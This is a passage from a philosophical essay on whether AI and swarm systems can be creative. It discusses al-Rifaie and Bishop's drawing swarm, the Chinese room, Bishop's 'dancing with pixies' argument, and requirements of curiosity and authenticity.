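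Defenders of the intention condition also do not have to claim that no machine can be an agent. In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2024) sets out the usual argument that agency requires intentional action, which requires mental states, which machines are unlikely to have. Helliwell argues that ruling out creative AI this way is less straightforward than it looks. A defender could agree and ask for evidence about the particular system.

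A successful trap would not by itself show that the hiders planned it. Researchers could check whether the hiders represent the finished trap before they start pushing objects, then alter that representation to see whether they build something else. If they did, the representation would guide their actions as a plan does, and defenders of the intentional agency condition who don't require consciousness would have less reason to exclude the hiders. If the researchers found only learned responses to each position, the trap could still count as creative on the ability account, but it would not meet the intentional agency condition.

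## Whether creativity requires understanding or experience

Suppose researchers found that the hiders represented the finished trap and followed that representation as a plan. Some critics would still deny that the hiders were creative, because a system might follow a plan without understanding it or experiencing anything. Mohammad Majid al-Rifaie and Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, take this view of their own drawing program, although they call it creative in a weaker sense.

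### A swarm that redraws pictures

*Creativity and Autonomy in Swarm Intelligence Systems*, by al-Rifaie, Bishop and Caines, describes the program most fully. A person sketches on a screen with a mouse, which gives the program a list of points. Twenty agents then chase these points one at a time. Whenever an agent moves, the program draws a line from its old position to its new one, and these lines make up the new drawing.

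Every agent follows two algorithms. The first, particle swarm optimisation, grew out of attempts to simulate flocking birds and schooling fish. Each agent remembers the best position it has found, meaning the one closest to the current point of the sketch, and it also knows the best position in the whole swarm. It calculates its new velocity *v*′ from its old velocity *v* and its position *x*:

*v*′ = *wv* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)

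Here *p* is the agent's own best position and *g* is the swarm's. The number *w* sets how much of its old velocity the agent keeps, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are usually 2, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent then adds the new velocity to its position. Suppose an agent is at 10 on the horizontal axis with a velocity of 2, its own best is 14, the swarm's best is 20 and *w* is 0.7. If the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.25, the new velocity is 1.4 + 4 + 5, or 10.4, and the agent moves to 20.4, just past the swarm's best position.

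The second algorithm, stochastic diffusion search, imitates an ant species in which a forager that finds food recruits a single nestmate. Each time the program evaluates an agent, there is a 1 per cent chance that it also does the following:

1. Test: it picks an agent at random and compares that agent's best position with another random agent's. The first agent is "active" if its position is at least as good and "inactive" otherwise. The program tests a second agent in the same way.
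2. Diffusion: if the first agent is inactive and the second is active, the first takes over the second's position. Otherwise the first jumps to a random place.

With 20 agents, this happens about once every five rounds. Each tested agent is about equally likely to be active or inactive, so the first one copies the second about a quarter of the time and jumps at random the rest of the time. That makes one random jump every six or seven rounds. (In the standard version of the search, active agents stay where they are, so random jumps are rarer.)

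The bird algorithm keeps pulling the agents towards the sketch, while the ant algorithm sends some of them to other parts of the canvas. Computer scientists call the first exploitation and the second exploration. In *Weak and Strong Computational Creativity*, al-Rifaie and Bishop link exploration to freedom and exploitation to constraint. They follow the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who thought that creativity needs both a free choice among alternatives and limits on that choice.

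They count a drawing as creative if it differs noticeably from the sketch but people can still recognise the subject. They compared the swarm with a simpler program that put marks at random distances and directions around each point. That program's drawings all looked much the same when the distances were small, and strayed too far from the sketch when the distances were six times larger. The swarm's drawings differed from one another but stayed recognisable, even though its agents could go anywhere on the canvas.

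The comparison with the random program is only modest evidence for the swarm. Al-Rifaie and Bishop judged the drawings by eye, and they showed only two settings of the random program, so a setting between those two might have done as well as the swarm. A fairer test would adjust the random program until people recognise its drawings as often as the swarm's, and then measure which program's drawings vary more.

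### Weak and strong computational creativity

al-Rifaie and Bishop borrow a distinction from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, weak AI is the view that computers only simulate thought, which can still be useful for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

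Weak computational creativity means simulating human creativity, and al-Rifaie and Bishop claim only this for their swarm. A strongly creative system would be autonomous and would genuinely understand what it was making. Bishop, in *Consciousness and Creativity*, adds that it would be conscious and autopoietic, meaning that it produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Al-Rifaie and Bishop's case for caution therefore needs one argument about understanding and another about consciousness.

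### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle imagined himself in a room with a set of English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes out sensible answers, so the people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
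2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

al-Rifaie and Bishop imagine that the symbols Searle passes out control a machine that makes art. People outside admire the results, while Searle doesn't know that there is any art. This is easy to picture with the drawing swarm, because anyone who worked out the 10.4 above without the surrounding explanation would have helped to draw a picture without knowing it. But the thought experiment is about understanding. It counts against strong creativity only because al-Rifaie and Bishop define strong creativity as requiring understanding.

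The most common objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and his notes, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both Searle and the system. The philosopher David Cole supports this by imagining a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind these answers, they can't both be Searle's, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands it. Cole's argument seems to expose a gap in Searle's,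 but it doesn't show that running the program creates a mind.

Others accept that a computer shut in a room couldn't understand anything, but think that one in a robot body might learn what words mean by seeing and handling things. Al-Rifaie and Bishop reply that a body isn't enough. Their example is a rat that an experimenter steers by stimulating its neurons with light. The rat has a working body and arguably a working brain, but the commands have nothing to do with its own needs and mean nothing to it. The two conclude that understanding requires "strong embodiment", in which movement and perception arise from the body's own needs. The rat is a good counterexample to the claim that any body is enough, but it less clearly counts against a robot that steers itself, since nobody sends that robot commands.

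### Could a group understand what no member does?

The systems reply matters especially for swarms, because a swarm might understand something that none of its agents does. Several thought experiments replace the single person in the room with a crowd. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons signal in the brain of someone in pain. He asked whether the whole population could plausibly be in pain when no individual was.

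Jack Copeland, another philosopher, replies that it is a fallacy to conclude that a group doesn't understand Chinese because none of its members do. Cole makes a similar point by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. He imagines the people of India carrying out the program and finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would result.

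Copeland is right about the logic, because a group can have properties that its members lack. A flock, for example, can be in two pieces although no boid is. This removes one reason for denying that a group understands something, but it doesn't give a reason for thinking that it does.

There is good reason to think that the drawing swarm doesn't understand its drawings. The agents chase one point at a time, and nothing in the program distinguishes a face from a chair. If someone shuffled the points of a portrait, the swarm would chase them in the same way and produce a tangle. Even a supporter of the systems reply can therefore deny that the swarm as a whole understands what it draws. A group of language models that could discuss a portrait, notice a missing ear and explain why it matters would be a much harder case.

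### Dancing with pixies

Bishop calls his argument about consciousness "dancing with pixies". In the version that Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, gives, it develops an idea of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a robot has conscious experiences purely because it runs a certain program on a certain input.
2. Once we fix the input, the program goes through a single sequence of states without branches.
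3. Which computational state a physical system is in depends on how an observer interprets its physical states.
4. An open physical system, such as a rock, is always changing slightly and never repeats a state exactly. An observer can therefore match its successive states to those of the program.
5. The rock then goes through the same computation as the robot, so it must have the same experiences.

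Bishop thinks we should reject this result, which would make everything conscious, and therefore reject the first step. Someone who already believes everything is conscious could accept the result.

Bishop supports the third step with a simple electronic component that gives these voltages:

| First input | Second input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
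| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the component calculates "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same component calculates "or".

The fourth step works in much the same way. Suppose a program cycles through states A, B and C. A counter that ticks from 1 to 6 goes through the same cycle twice if we let 1 and 4 stand for A, 2 and 5 for B, and 3 and 6 for C. We could map the states of a drawing swarm's run in a similar way by recording the sketch and all the random numbers. By Bishop's reasoning, a rock next to the computer would then implement the same run.

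The philosopher David Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of the program. The program would have done something else if its input had been different, whereas the rock would have gone through the same changes whatever anyone had sketched. Chalmers thinks a system must have this sensitivity to input to count as running the program. Matching a rock to every possible input would quickly take more states than there are atoms in the known universe, even for a trivial program.

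Bishop replies by imagining removing the unused branches from the robot's program one at a time. Given the same input, the robot still goes through the same states, and it is hard to see how a branch it never uses could affect what it feels. Ron Chrisley points out that removing a branch also removes the test that decides whether to take it, so the robot's physical activity changes.

To answer Chrisley, Bishop describes four robots that run the same program in front of a red card. The first has a working colour sensor, and the second has a working sensor with a red light always shining on it. The third has a faulty sensor that always registers red, and the fourth has circuits that supply the value for red whatever its sensor does. Bishop thinks that all four must have the same experience, because the program receives the same value in each. But a compiler, the software that translates a program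 into machine instructions, might remove the fourth robot's colour test because the result never varies. Bishop finds it absurd that the robot's experience could depend on the choice of compiler.

This answer is not decisive. The fourth robot can't respond to colour at all, so anyone who agrees with Chalmers that such sensitivity matters can say that its experience may differ from the first robot's. On that view, the choice of compiler might matter too, because it can change how the machine would respond. Percy (2024) argues that the debate can't be fully settled at the level of principle. The argument may not apply to certain complex programs, though no one has specified such a program so far.

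Even if Bishop is right that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, it doesn't follow that creativity requires consciousness. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) considers the possibility that creativity is mostly subconscious, and notes that some philosophers accept unconscious intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something without being conscious. If a mathematician wakes up with the solution to a problem, much of the work probably happened without awareness. A defender of Bishop could reply that the mathematician still has to recognise the solution.

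### Does an agent that seeks novelty have curiosity?

Brainard's requirement of curiosity is a third demand, because it concerns what drives a creator rather than what the creator understands or feels. Brainard begins with two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a guidebook, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest along the way. Only the second is creative. Gaut's explanation is that a creative person can't know in advance both exactly what they are aiming at and how to achieve it. Brainard builds on this:

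1. If creators can't know this in advance, they learn something by creating.
2. Creativity also requires agency.
3. It would be very surprising if the creator's agency had nothing to do with what they learn, so they must be acting partly in order to learn.
4. Being motivated to learn is curiosity, so creativity requires curiosity.

The third step is open to doubt. Suppose a carpenter loses the guidebook, has to deliver the dollhouse by Friday and improvises only to get paid. The dollhouse may be highly original, and the carpenter may learn a lot from building it, but the learning is a by-product. Brainard could reply that the carpenter must at least want to find out what will work. But if wanting that counts as curiosity, the curiosity requirement excludes far less.

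Brainard adopts a test from the philosopher Lani Watson, who says we shouldn't call someone curious about a subject if they turn down free information about it. Saunders and Gero's agents would probably pass, since they fetch new images when they get bored. However, the test can only rule curiosity out, so an agent that passes may still lack it.

Wanting novelty is also different from wanting to learn. Suppose an agent can watch either a repeating pattern or television static, and tries to predict what it will see. Over four viewings of each, its error on the pattern falls from 10 to 6, 3 and 1, while its error on the static stays at 10. If its reward equals its error, it earns 20 from the pattern and 40 from the static, so it will prefer the static. If its reward is the fall in its error, it earns 9 from the pattern and nothing from the static. Rewarding the fall in error makes the agent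 behave much more as if it were curious in Brainard's sense.

Brainard denies that AI is curious, partly because it pursues nothing unless told to. This reason fits the language models of 2023, the only systems Brainard was discussing, better than it fits an agent that explores without prompting. Brainard would probably still deny that such an agent is curious, because in Brainard's account learning has to matter to the learner. Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss rewards for exploration and call the result an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation. People can find a task interesting in itself, or change it to make it more interesting, while these agents pursue what their training rewards.

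A lack of intelligence wouldn't stop a swarm from being curious, since Brainard accepts that other animals are curious and that curiosity doesn't take much intelligence. But Brainard gives no test for whether learning matters to a system. An agent rewarded for learning seeks information and stops when there is nothing left to learn, so it behaves as a curious agent would. Whether it also has the motivation depends on what it means for learning to matter to a system.

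### Runco's demand for authenticity

The psychologist Mark Runco helped establish the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness, but he now thinks the definition needs more. In *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity* (2023), he discusses adding surprise, value, authenticity and intentionality, and considers the last two the most useful for distinguishing human from artificial creativity. In a 2025 review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, he explains authenticity as honest self-expression and intentionality as mindful choice, such as deciding to keep exploring instead of taking the first solution that comes to mind.

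Runco reasons that if AI can satisfy the standard definition, the definition must be too liberal. A critic could just as easily conclude that AI is creative, so Runco needs an independent reason for changing the definition. He gives one by comparing a student who hands in a polished assignment that a chatbot wrote with a student who hands in a rougher one based on their own ideas. A teacher who wants to encourage creativity should care how each student produced the work. Similarly, Runco denies that submarines swim, partly because describing how a submarine moves wouldn't help anyone learn to swim.

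Teachers and psychologists have good reason to study how people create, but that doesn't show that a different process can't be creative. Planes fly, even though a description of a jet engine wouldn't help a bird. Runco points out in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025) that we can only infer a process from a finished product. The same is true of human work when nobody watched the person make it.

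Honest self-expression also seems too strict a requirement for people. A composer might write a brilliant, cheerful tune to advertise a product they despise, and a novelist might imitate another writer's voice so well that their own disappears. Both can be creative without being authentic in Runco's sense. Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026), in *The authenticity gap*, say that AI approximates only surface features of authenticity and lacks the grounding in experience that human creativity has. Requiring that grounding handles the composer example better, since the composer does have such experience, but it again raises the question of whether a machine can have experiences.

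### Judging the output or the whole process

Much of this disagreement is about what people are judging. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist perspective, in which creativity depends only on whether the output is new, surprising and valuable, from an ontological one, in which it also depends on the process, the person and the social setting. They conclude that agents built on language models are creative from the functionalist perspective, though not at the highest level, but lack important parts of ontological creativity.

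Such agents have made some progress on the process and the setting, because they can evaluate their own output, try again and respond to other agents. Franceschelli and Musolesi still see three gaps: intrinsic motivation, continual learning, and intentions together with a personality. An observer could investigate part of each:

| Gap | What an observer could check | What people could still dispute |
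| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic motivation | Whether the system chooses or changes tasks without a prompt | Whether it finds them interesting |
| Continual learning | Whether experience changes the model itself, and not just its notes | Very little |
| Intentions and personality | Whether lasting aims and plans guide its choices | Whether it is conscious of them |

Some of the ontological perspective can therefore be measured. But Franceschelli and Musolesi link all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. They suggest that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that a system must also be sentient to *be* creative, at least by stricter definitions.

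Some researchers expect groups of agents to be more creative. Competition may push agents towards riskier ideas, while cooperation may make the results more coherent. Both would mainly improve the output. Models without experiences are unlikely to gain them by debating one another, unless a network can have experiences of its own, as in Ned Block's thought experiment about whether people connected to function like a brain could together feel pain.

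### What behaviour cannot settle

A study of pigeons illustrates the limits of behavioural evidence. al-Rifaie and colleagues describe how Shigeru Watanabe had adults sort children's paintings into good and bad ones, then trained pigeons to peck only at the good ones. The pigeons then classified new paintings correctly. This shows that they can detect features that go with human approval, but not that they enjoy the paintings. Bowerbirds raise a similar question because they decorate display areas with shells, glass and bones to attract mates. al-Rifaie and colleagues think we may never know whether choosing a mate in this way involves anything like human aesthetic judgement.

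Suppose two swarms would behave identically in every possible situation, but only one has experiences. Any test based on behaviour, including the rerun test and Watson's test for curiosity, would give them the same score. Looking inside the swarms could show whether they form plans or keep learning, but if Searle and Bishop are right, even a complete listing of the programs wouldn't show that either swarm understands or feels anything.

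One reply to Searle is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so demanding more of a machine would be inconsistent. A defender of Searle can answer that other people also have brains like ours. That similarity is a reasonable basis for crediting people with understanding, but it gives little guidance about swarms, which differ from us in many ways.

Dorin and Korb think that research on creativity can go ahead without settling whether creativity requires understanding or experience. They reject the view that a system without understanding can't be creative, but their argument doesn't depend on this. If a system behaved in a convincingly creative way and then failed a deeper test for consciousness, they would regret the limitation but wouldn't count it as a defect in the explanation of the behaviour. Runco might object that this ignores the process, but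 Dorin and Korb's definition is about the procedures that generate patterns, so it covers at least part of the process. An explanation of how the two identical swarms' rules make unusual drawings more likely could be correct for both swarms. Searle could accept that explanation and still deny that either swarm knows what it has drawn.
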